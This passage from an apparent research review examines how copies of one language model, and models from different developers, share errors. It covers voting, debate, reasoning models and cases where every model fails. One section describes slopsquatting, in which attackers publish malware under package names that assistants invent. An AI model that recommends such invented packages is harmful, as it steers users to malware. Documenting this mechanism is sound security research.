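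These were small models by 2026 standards, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. The ρ of 0.9 therefore applies to these models on hard estimation questions. The same experiment gives lower values on other tasks.

### Attempts to make copies differ

Raising the temperature makes the copies' answers differ more, but it barely changed a team's error in the Fermi study. This is because the higher temperature lowered the shared variance A by only 3–4% and raised the noise B by a similar amount.

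Fortuna and Bertalanič also altered the activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text) of one model with 7 billion weights. They pushed copies in opposite directions, for example one towards working down from a large total and another towards working up from a single unit. This changed the teams' answers but not their average error. Moderate random noise made the copies' errors less alike, lowering ρ by 0.62, but raised the team's error by 0.54 orders of magnitude. Reducing the correlation between errors doesn't help if it comes from making each copy worse.

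One internal change, skipping one of the model's 28 layers, did reduce the team's error by about 11%. The researchers skipped the same layer in every copy, so the gain came from improving the model, not from making the copies differ. The result comes from one model and 150 questions, and the researchers treat the change as a candidate for further testing.

Giving copies different instructions is a more natural way to get variety. The Fermi study tried five templates, such as comparing the quantity with a familiar one, bracketing it between two bounds, or working backwards from its units. This trial used a pool of five different models, so it is only indirect evidence on copies of one model. The error fell by 4.6%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the six prompt changes tested. Another change had the models list the factors to multiply and left the arithmetic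 to a calculator. This raised the share of answers that were off by a factor of more than 100 from 51.5% to 66.9%. Correct multiplication didn't help because the models were choosing the wrong factors.

Giving every copy a better prompt helped more than variety did. Partway through the study, the researchers switched to a prompt that told the models to break the quantity into factors and keep track of units and powers of ten. In the six models that ran both versions, the mean error of a single answer fell by about 8%, from 2.53 to 2.34 orders of magnitude. That was several times what a typical team of thirty gained by averaging. Jo's car-wash experiment had a similar result, since the instruction that greatly improved Sonnet 4.5's answers went to every copy.

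### Different strategies in a mathematics competition

A more direct test of giving each voter its own strategy took place in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3). This competition sets 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and gives each entry five hours on one graphics processor. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry that ran eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on each problem at a temperature of 1.0. The copies could write and run Python code. If four of them agreed on an answer, the program stopped the others. It then chose the final answer by a vote that gave more weight to confident attempts.

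When all eight copies received the same prompt, the entry averaged 39.3 over 21 runs. Nitarach then wrote three alternative prompts. One told the model to try small cases first, another to work backwards from the constraints, and the third to classify the problem and recall standard techniques for it.

| Prompts for the eight copies | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| All standard | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
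| Five standard, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three standard, five alternative | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| All "small cases first" | 37 |
| All "work backwards" | 39 |
| All "classify, then solve" | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that more variety leads to worse performance, but the results show only that the mixtures brought no large gain. The standard set-up's scores ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and each mixture ran only once. The mixtures' scores of 40, 40 and 38 are therefore indistinguishable from the baseline, and a gain or loss of a point or two could not be detected. A fourth strategy, writing code first, shows how misleading a single run can be. It scored 41 the first time, then 38 and 34.

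The paper's explanation is that random sampling at a temperature of 1.0 already makes the errors independent, so using different prompts can't improve the results. Its evidence is 19 estimates of the correlation between attempts at a single problem, all negative. But the formula makes these estimates negative whatever the data. It starts with the share of pairs of attempts that are both right and subtracts the square of the success rate on that problem. If v of N attempts are right, the correlation simplifies to −1/(N − 1) whatever v is. This gives −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, exactly the values in the paper. The estimates therefore don't show whether the copies tend to fail on the same problems, which can only be seen by comparing results across problems.

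The model produced many right answers that the vote didn't return. According to an analysis by the competition's organisers that Nitarach cites, at least one of twenty attempts was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, and at least one of a hundred on about 49. The entry's average score was six points below the first figure. Changing the model mattered more than changing the prompts, since eight copies of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B averaged 31.0. With 32 copies of that model, the score fell to 26 because the time limit left less time for each attempt.

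simplycurious.blog's *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* describes one person's tests on small models at home. Rewording the questions or giving the model a persona left its mistakes much the same. Translating the questions into Chinese, Hindi or Spanish did change which ones the model missed. But when it was wrong in two languages, it chose the same wrong option 53% of the time, while chance would give about 33%. This is weak evidence, from informal tests of small models. It does suggest that a change can spread a model's failures over different questions without spreading its wrong answers over different options, and a vote also needs the wrong answers to scatter.

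### Debate among copies

Another proposal is to let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own, which in theory lets a copy that made a mistake learn from one that didn't. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this over three rounds, using the first round as the baseline because the copies had not yet seen each other's answers.

In teams of five, debate reduced the typical spread of the copies' answers by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. By the third round, for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the questions. The median change in the shared variance A was only −0.9%. The mean error was 2.281 orders of magnitude for a single copy, 2.251 for five averaged copies, and 2.233 for the same five after debate. This total reduction of 2.1% required fifteen times as much generated text as a single answer.

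The small gain from the later rounds probably didn't come from the debate either. In a second set of runs, each copy revised its answer after seeing only its own earlier one. On realFP, this reduced the error by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 when the copies saw their teammates' answers. The difference could be chance, but the results don't suggest that reading other copies' work helped. The copies' answers also moved further apart when they revised alone, while they converged in debate.

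A software fault affected these later rounds. In 22.5% of the same-model teams, the software misread a number and showed an agent a different answer from the one its teammate had written. Leaving those teams out did not change the result. The copies in these experiments became almost unanimous but remained about as wrong as before, so agreement after a debate is poor evidence that an answer is right.

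### Where repeated sampling brings large gains

On some tasks, asking a model repeatedly removes a large part of its error. *When More Sampling Hurts* analyses answers that other researchers had released, including up to 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A third model, with only about a billion weights, made 256 attempts at each of 500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark. The vote picked the most common answer:

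| Model and test | One answer right | Vote right | Share of errors removed | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | about 43% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | about 57% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH | 27% | 45% | about 25% | 0.40 |

Here ρ refers to right and wrong answers, but 1 − ρ is still the fraction of the variance that comes from noise. That fraction was more than half for these models, compared with about a tenth in the Fermi study. On a word problem, a model that can usually do the arithmetic may make a mistake in one attempt and not in the next, and a vote removes such mistakes, whereas a typical Fermi estimate went wrong in the same direction on every attempt.

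The gain from voting doesn't depend only on the amount of noise. The smallest model had the lowest ρ, yet voting removed the smallest share of its errors, because a vote helps only where the right answer is the most common one. The model had a better than even chance of being right on only 20% of the problems. The vote was right on 45% because on many others the wrong answers were spread over enough values to leave the right one the most common. Its accuracy levelled off after about 64 attempts, although at least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems.

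An average gain can also hide losses on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two small models on 198 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. Voting raised a Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and a Llama model's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Gains of as much as 66 or 70 percentage points on a few questions outweighed many smaller losses.

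Repeated attempts also help stronger models less in some tests. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite 2025 work by Chuang and colleagues in which taking the median of thirty attempts helped weak models a great deal and the strongest not at all. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that voting suited models whose answers varied a lot from run to run, and that newer models solve many of the same problems in one attempt. If so, the remaining errors will include fewer slips and a larger share of stable mistakes. This pattern does not always hold, since in the table voting removed a larger share of errors for Llama 3 70B than for the smaller Llama 3 8B.

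### Reasoning models and confident mistakes

The Fermi study did not include models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five tests, and in all ten comparisons wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on than with it off. The result also held when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model had failed at least twice in each mode, in all nine comparisons with enough such questions. This makes it less likely that the result arises only because reasoning leaves the hardest questions unsolved and wrong answers cluster more on those.

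Reasoning also made errors rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight attempts were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly offset each other when Althoubi measured how much voting helped. On the MATH problems, going from one attempt to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and other models. On the other four tests, it removed about 16% of reasoning models' errors and 9% of other models' errors. Voting helped reasoning models because their copies still made some random errors, but it left most of their errors in place.

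Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help. Althoubi tried seven such schemes on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, higher confidence in the final answer tended to predict an error when reasoning was on and a right answer when it was off.

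*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined whether agreement among copies is a sign of correctness. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate course each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The cheaper GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was slightly more accurate, at 52% against 48% for GPT-4.1.

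On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who asked, even though their prompts differed. On average, only 2.5 participants tested each question with a given model and set-up, so the 28% would probably fall with more participants. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1 mini's runs agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 28% of the time with step-by-step instructions and 39% of the time without them.

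GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length by default, so these rates don't carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. In an exploratory check of three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Ding also found high agreement on wrong answers. There is still little evidence on the newest reasoning models, and Althoubi's models had at most 32 billion weights. Neither study supports the assumption that copies of stronger models will share a smaller proportion of their errors.

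Rating tasks show a similar limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), each model rated the same items ten times. With one of the prompts, the ten ratings were equivalent to between about 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones, depending on the model. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, an unlimited number of ratings would have been equivalent to between 1.04 and 3.13 independent ones. The correlation between a model's repeated ratings did not appear to depend on the model's size or family, or on whether it reasoned by default.

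### Errors that stay hidden because they repeat

Some methods for catching a model's errors rely on disagreement between samples, so they miss mistakes that recur in every sample. Tan and colleagues tested four detection methods and found that all had clear weaknesses on such self-consistent errors. One of them measures how widely the meanings of the answers vary. According to Althoubi's summary, this method scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 where random guessing scores 0.5. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding information from a second model.

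Repeated errors can also be useful to an attacker. Programming assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name in the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, so an attacker can publish malware under a name the model invented and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. An attacker can find these names by querying the model, without contacting the victim, but the attack works only if the model recommends the same name again in another session.

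Spracklen and colleagues (2025) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. They also examined how repeatable the names were and whether they persisted at different temperatures. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, reran their prompts on five newer models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages these models mentioned didn't exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. Churilov drew only one answer per prompt, so this study can't show how often copies of one model repeat a name. But the overlap does show that some of these names are far from random, since five separately trained models produced them.

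Attackers don't seem to exploit most of the invented package names. About 1% of them had an owner within six months of Churilov's runs. However, at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries removed, and after the runs someone published malware under one of the invented names. If copies of a popular assistant tend to recommend such a name, they can direct many unconnected users to the same malicious package.

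### What causes the shared part

Repeated sampling shows how large the shared error is but not what causes it. Every copy will be marked wrong in the same way if the model learned a false fact, misreads an ambiguous question or is graded against a wrong answer key. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change something other than the number of copies.

All fifteen models in the Fermi study overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if drawn towards a value of about a million. This explained a median of 17% of the shared variance, so most of that variance had other sources. Fortuna and Bertalanič also fitted a simple correction to questions with known answers. It removed each model's overall bias but left the question-specific errors in place, and the total gain for teams of thirty was only 4.3%, compared with 1.5% without the correction. They also checked the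 answer key and flagged 29 of the 529 questions as suspicious. Four of the flagged answers could be verified independently, and in all four the models were right and the key was wrong. Removing all 29 questions made little difference to the results, so faulty answers were not the main cause of the shared errors.

On multiple-choice tests, copies agree partly because they pick the same position in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, according to Althoubi.

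Training may be another reason that copies give similar answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term "generative monoculture" for models whose output on a task is less varied than the data they learned from. It showed this effect in writing and programming tasks and found it hard to mitigate. The researchers did not have the full training data. Low variety is not itself an error, but copies that choose from a narrower range of answers are more likely to agree. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) surveys possible causes of low variety. The cause researchers have identified most consistently is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, in which developers shape it into an assistant. Ding also suggests that post-training could make a model repeat one answer more often without making that answer more accurate, but did not test this.

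Causes specific to one model's training can't explain all shared errors. In the Fermi study, different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. Even with the pull towards a common magnitude removed, the average errors of two models correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Similar training texts or features of the questions could produce this correlation, and copies of a single model would share both.

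## Comparisons of different models on the same questions

If copies of one model share most of their errors, a possible remedy is to replace some of them with models from other developers. These have different weights, and usually different architectures and training data, so they might fail on different questions. However, the fifteen models in the Fermi study tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, which is a reason to doubt this. Other researchers have tested the idea on many more models by counting how often they fail together on the same questions.

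### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

Two models can share errors in two ways. They can fail on the same questions, and when both fail they can choose the same wrong answer. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions with four options and each get 80 right, as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 10 |

Suppose also that on six of the ten questions both miss, they choose the same wrong option.

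The simplest measure is how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It uses only those ten questions and comes to 60%, whereas two models that picked at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The measure doesn't account for how often both models fail, so two models that shared only one failure, and chose the same wrong option there, would score 100%.

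Error consistency uses the whole table but ignores which wrong option each model chose. A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 of the 100 questions. If they failed independently, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, for a total of 68%. Error consistency is the excess over this figure divided by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Because A and B have the same accuracy, this equals the error correlation ρ of the earlier sections. The correction for accuracy is needed because two independent models are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions if each has 90% accuracy, but on only 50% if each has 50% accuracy.

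Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticize error consistency for giving a perfect score to two models that are always wrong but choose different wrong options. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), counts a match only when both models choose the same option. A and B do so on 76 of the 100 questions. Independent models with the same accuracies would both choose the right option on 64% of questions and the same wrong option on a third of the 4% that both miss, so they would match on 65.3%. CAPA is therefore (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A score of 0 means that two models match as often as independent models with their accuracies would, and a negative score means that they match less often.

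CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to each option. For every question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, while the other gives them 51% and 49%. If only the top choice counts, the models disagree completely. CAPA calculates their agreement on this question as about 0.50, which better describes two undecided models.

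All of these measures compare two models at a time. Pairwise results aren't enough to work out how often a whole group fails together, as Chen's three-voter example showed, so some of the studies below count group failures directly.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options.

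On Hugging Face, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

A few pairs of models behaved almost like a single model. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Someone who buys from two suppliers to get a second opinion could therefore end up with two nearly identical models.

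They then used a regression to find which pairs agree most. On Hugging Face, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, since the fitted coefficients imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 5.0 points on Hugging Face.

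One reason may be that accurate models get ordinary questions right and mainly miss those with a tempting wrong option. They would then agree more often when wrong even if their training had not become more alike. The regression can't rule this out, because it contains no information about individual questions.

Both leaderboards use exam questions, so Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They measured how far each rating was from a human rating, and these distances correlated at about 0.65 between models from different companies. The researchers did the human ratings themselves, for 450 of the 1,800 combinations. If a human rater was unusually strict about one applicant, every model would seem to have made the same error.

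Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of widely used models became more alike as the models became more capable. CAPA corrects for accuracy, so the trend doesn't arise only because stronger models agree on more right answers. Both studies date from 2025 and used models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which their developers have since replaced.

### Tests on newer models

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and a version of xAI's Grok. Each model answered the questions from ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one was wrong.

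The study also used a stricter baseline than random choice. For each pair of models, the baseline was how often the wrong answers of the other 36 models coincided on the same questions, so a tempting wrong option that attracts most models doesn't count as evidence that two particular models are alike. The pairs still shared more wrong answers than the baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar writing.

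Tieman and Markou measured that likeness from the models' answers to 100 separate open-ended prompts, using a file-compression program. Two texts that share patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To remove similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often, they repeated the procedure on scrambled versions of each text. On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, with accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant. The average rank correlation was modest, at −0.216.

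Similarity of meaning alone barely predicted the excess, which was 0.141 for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. Checking whether two models' answers express the same ideas is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will fail together.

The baseline assumes that each model's failures fall on questions at random, at that model's overall error rate. If some questions are hard for all models, pairs will fail together more often than the baseline predicts, and part of the measured excess will come from the difficulty of the questions.

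Li and Hai studied committees that approve or reject, which is closer to how organisations might use several models as reviewers. The models judged whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is correct, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a popular misconception. Each of the 28 models voted four times on each of 1,557 items, for a total of 174,384 votes. With only two possible answers, models that are both wrong on an item always give the same wrong answer.

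For repeated runs of one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. For pairs of openly available models from different families, the mean was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. Different models are therefore less correlated than copies, but still far from independent. In the one-factor model, a majority vote among an unlimited number of models with 80% accuracy and a latent correlation of 0.59 would still be wrong 13.7% of the time, removing about a third of a single model's errors.

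The correlations vary widely around that average. Li and Hai calculate that a majority vote among unlimited models would leave between 21% and 90% of a single model's error, based on the 5th and 95th percentiles of the measured correlations. The average excludes pairs with a model that approves or rejects nearly everything, because Li and Hai could not estimate a correlation for those pairs.

Measured correlations can help an organisation choose how many approvals to require. Li and Hai estimated the correlations from half of the items and tested the resulting rules on the other half. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold according to the severity of the two kinds of mistake, while assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50, and allowing for the correlations reduced it further to 50.77. The correlations changed the best threshold in about 41% of cases,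 but most of the improvement came from accounting for the severity of the mistakes.

### Questions that no model answers correctly

If every model in a group is wrong, choosing among their answers can't help. In a June 2026 preprint, Chen measured how often this happens (the all-wrong rate, β) among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 mathematics problems with open-ended answers, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%.

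Chen also fitted a Gaussian model to how often each pair of the 67 models failed together. It predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. The simpler one-factor version predicted 2.1%. In random subsets of the pool, the shortfall grew steadily with the number of models. Chen concludes that all the models fail at once on a small group of problems, as in the common-shock model described earlier.

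Seventeen problems is a small count, and the 95% interval for β is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors can also make a problem look impossible. Chen's first grading program misscored models that gave long answers, so Chen regraded all the answers and reports the corrected figures. Chen found the same result on programming problems, which were graded by running the programs. All 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems, but the counts are again small and the interval is wide, from 2.6% to 17.6%.

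*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* includes 305 multiple-choice questions, and all 15 models it tested got the same five wrong. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 questions about cancer care, some on official treatment guidelines and others on individual cases. For 845 of them, no model gave a fully correct answer.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model right | At least one model right | All models wrong |
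|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| GPQA science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Colombian law, multiple choice | 15 | 305 | 90.5% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Cancer care | 9 | 2,005 | 34.2% | 57.9% | 42.1% |

The cancer figures depend on strict grading, and a more generous standard would lower the all-wrong rate. For 481 of the 845 questions, all nine models received partial credit, which usually meant that they mentioned something relevant without following the right line of reasoning. The best three models together covered 50.7% of the questions, and the other six added only 7.2 percentage points.

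Multiple choice makes joint failure look rarer than it is. If 52 models all guessed at random among four options, the chance that every one of them missed would be about one in three million, so a correct answer from at least one model doesn't mean that any model knew it. Chen tested this by giving 79 of the GPQA questions to models again without the options. Ten questions (12.7%) were then missed by every model, compared with none in the multiple-choice version, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The subject matter was the same, so the format made the difference. However, a panel of five models graded the open answers, and if they were all too strict in the same way, the count of joint failures would be too high.

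### Voting against the best single model

Most people who combine models want to beat the best single model, and a majority vote often doesn't. In the Colombian test, the majority vote scored 84.3%, about six points below the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote would have helped someone who didn't know which model to trust. But if the models had had the same accuracies and made their errors independently, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time.

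The models failed on the same questions, and when they did, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random choice among three wrong options would produce a match only a third of the time, although some wrong options are probably more tempting than others to any reader.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member when the models' errors are independent. If one model is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 75% of the time, their majority is right 91.9% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority scored 10 points below the best member on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and 2 points below it on a mixture of easier tests. Some of that loss comes from mixing strong and weak models.

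The alternative to voting is to send each question to the model most likely to get it right. On Chen's easier mixture, always choosing the right model for each question would have scored 96.7%, against 92.3% for the best single model. A program trained to choose a model from the question's wording scored 90.6% on held-out questions, where the best single model scored 90.1%. More elaborate versions did no better. When Chen gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the best overall model every time.

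Chen attributes this to how little information a question's text contains about which strong model will be right when the strong models disagree. Better clues may exist. Chen trained these programs only on the easier mixture, so we don't know how much they could gain on harder questions, where there is more room for improvement.

### Gains from mixing models of similar quality

Mixing different models can still help. Chen compared groups of different models with repeated answers from the best one, to separate the effect of different failures from the effect of unequal quality. The six models scored between 74% and 86.5% on the same test. Right-or-wrong scores had a correlation of 0.80 among repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models. Under the formula for the effective number of votes, three answers are equivalent to about 1.15 independent ones at a correlation of 0.80,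 and about 1.63 at 0.42.

The mixed groups of three were 2.7 points more accurate on average. Chen repeated the calculation with 60 different ways of splitting the samples, and the mixed groups were more accurate every time, by 1.0 to 5.0 points. On the mathematics problems, where different models' errors correlated at 0.59, the advantage fell to 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Chen considers the gain supported in one setting but not established in general.

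A gain of two or three points fits the results of Li and Hai, whose committees of three copies did hardly any better than one copy. It also fits the theorem from Turkmen and colleagues that a slightly weaker model can be worth adding if it fails on different questions. Someone has to measure how much weaker the model is on the task in question, because choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the difference is small.

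Differences between models are useful in training as well. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, in 12 pairings. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training, presumably because it was learning something it didn't already know. A model that is usually worse makes a vote less accurate, but in training the stronger model can learn from the few cases where the weaker one does better.

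### Forecasts and errors nobody could avoid

Averaging people's forecasts has a good record, so forecasting seems a natural use for a group of models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

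Three forecasts with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Because some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right. Removing them hardly changed the average correlation.

Spiro's interpretation of the result, that the three models work almost as a single forecaster, is too strong because each model's error includes the outcome. Errors therefore correlate even between models that have nothing in common. If half of the events happen and two forecasters give random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.22, independent of each other and of the events, their errors still correlate at about 0.84. Averaging the three forecasts can't remove much of the error when the correlations are this high, but most of the remaining error could be ordinary uncertainty about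 the future.

Other figures in the study are better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts does not remove a bias they share. The models were also much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd. Their average squared errors were between 0.161 and 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the crowd, so a good part of their error was avoidable. The comparison is not quite fair, because the crowd could follow the news while a question was open and the models received only its title and background. The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

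### Is a hard question a shared error?

The strength of all these findings depends on what the researchers expected independent models to do. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that researchers choose this expectation and that their choice can determine the result. Nikhil Garg also co-authored the study by Kim and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues compared models with random choice among wrong options, and Goel and colleagues with independent models of the same accuracy. Neither accounted for some questions being harder than others. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses them to calculate how likely the model is to be right. Agreement beyond what these probabilities predict counts as excess. Once they included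 difficulty, the excess shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This could mean that the models were never unusually alike. But the method estimates a question's difficulty from the same models whose similarity it's meant to test. If every model fails a question because the models resemble each other, the method still classes the question as hard.

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which are all built in the same way. The forests seemed independent of each other when analysed alone, but their similarity appeared when the researchers added other kinds of programs, including 25 artificial ones that failed at random. Likewise, OpenAI's models on HELM seemed unrelated until the analysis included models from other companies.

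Jo and colleagues also prove that this problem has no purely statistical solution. For any pattern of joint failures, some baseline with enough hidden characteristics makes the models look independent, so researchers have to decide beforehand which sources of agreement they regard as normal. For HELM, they can't tell whether the models are independent or the set is too uniform to reveal their similarity. On Hugging Face, the models split into two groups by developer and model family, and question type didn't explain the split. They conclude that some excess similarity there is real.

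The objection matters less for redundancy than for the claim that models are becoming copies of each other. Most of the models may get a question wrong because it is hard or because they learned from the same text, and redundancy fails in both cases. In Eckhardt and Lee's model of software, described earlier, the versions share no training but still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. The all-wrong rates and the vote scores don't use a baseline, so the objection doesn't affect them. They do depend on which questions and models the researchers chose. Adding a model cannot raise the all-wrong rate, but a harder test usually will.

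The averages reported by Kim and colleagues are still accurate, but on HELM they no longer show that the models are more alike than the questions alone would make them. Their finding that models from the same company agree more often is safer, because all the pairs answered the same questions. The gap that Tieman and Markou found between pairs with similar and dissimilar writing is also safer, because a difficult question affects both kinds of pair.

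The trend that Goel and colleagues report is more open to question. As models improve, the questions they still miss will increasingly be the very hard ones, those with a misleading option, and those with a wrong answer in the key. Their errors would therefore agree more often even if the models were as different from one another as before. CAPA corrects for accuracy but not for this, and the reanalysis by Jo and colleagues concerned the average similarity of models, not its growth over time. It remains unclear whether newer models reason more alike, but there is better evidence that stronger models make more similar mistakes, for whatever reason.

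### What makes different models fail together

How to reduce shared errors depends on their cause. If bad questions cause them, the models don't need to change. If similar training causes them, buying a model from another company may not help, but training one on different material might.

Checking the questions by hand can identify flawed ones. The Colombian researchers examined the ten that the fewest models answered correctly. Two referred to a government resolution that the models hadn't received, one depended on a court ruling more recent than the models' training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Of the five questions that no model answered correctly, one was ambiguous, one concerned a point on which lawyers disagree, and one needed the missing resolution. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none", and the researchers observed that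 models tend to prefer a specific option to such answers. So perhaps only these two show a habit the models share. Ten questions from one test are too few to show how common this is elsewhere, and the shared wrong answers on the other questions probably have different causes.

In the newer data, models from the same company fail together only slightly more often than models from different companies, which suggests that the main cause isn't particular to each developer. In Chen's pool of 15 models, right-or-wrong scores correlated at 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 across families on the easier mixture, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on items that deserved rejection after adjusting for the models' ability. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Models of similar ability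 tended to resemble each other, regardless of which company made them.

That points to something most developers have in common. Spiro lists three candidates: overlapping training text from the internet, similar methods of training on human feedback, and the shared transformer architecture. There is some indirect evidence for the first. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Metaculus forecasters overestimated the chance of events on largely the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have picked up these tendencies from what people had written. But the correlation is based on only five topics and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

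None of these studies can separate the effects of data, post-training and architecture, because models from different companies differ in all three, and many of the details are secret. Among models on Hugging Face, those with the same architecture agreed more, but they often descend from the same base model and so share training data too. A proper test would train several models that differ in only one of these respects and compare their errors. For now, someone who needs models that fail on different questions has to measure their errors on the task, since neither the developer's name nor a difference in style is a reliable guide.

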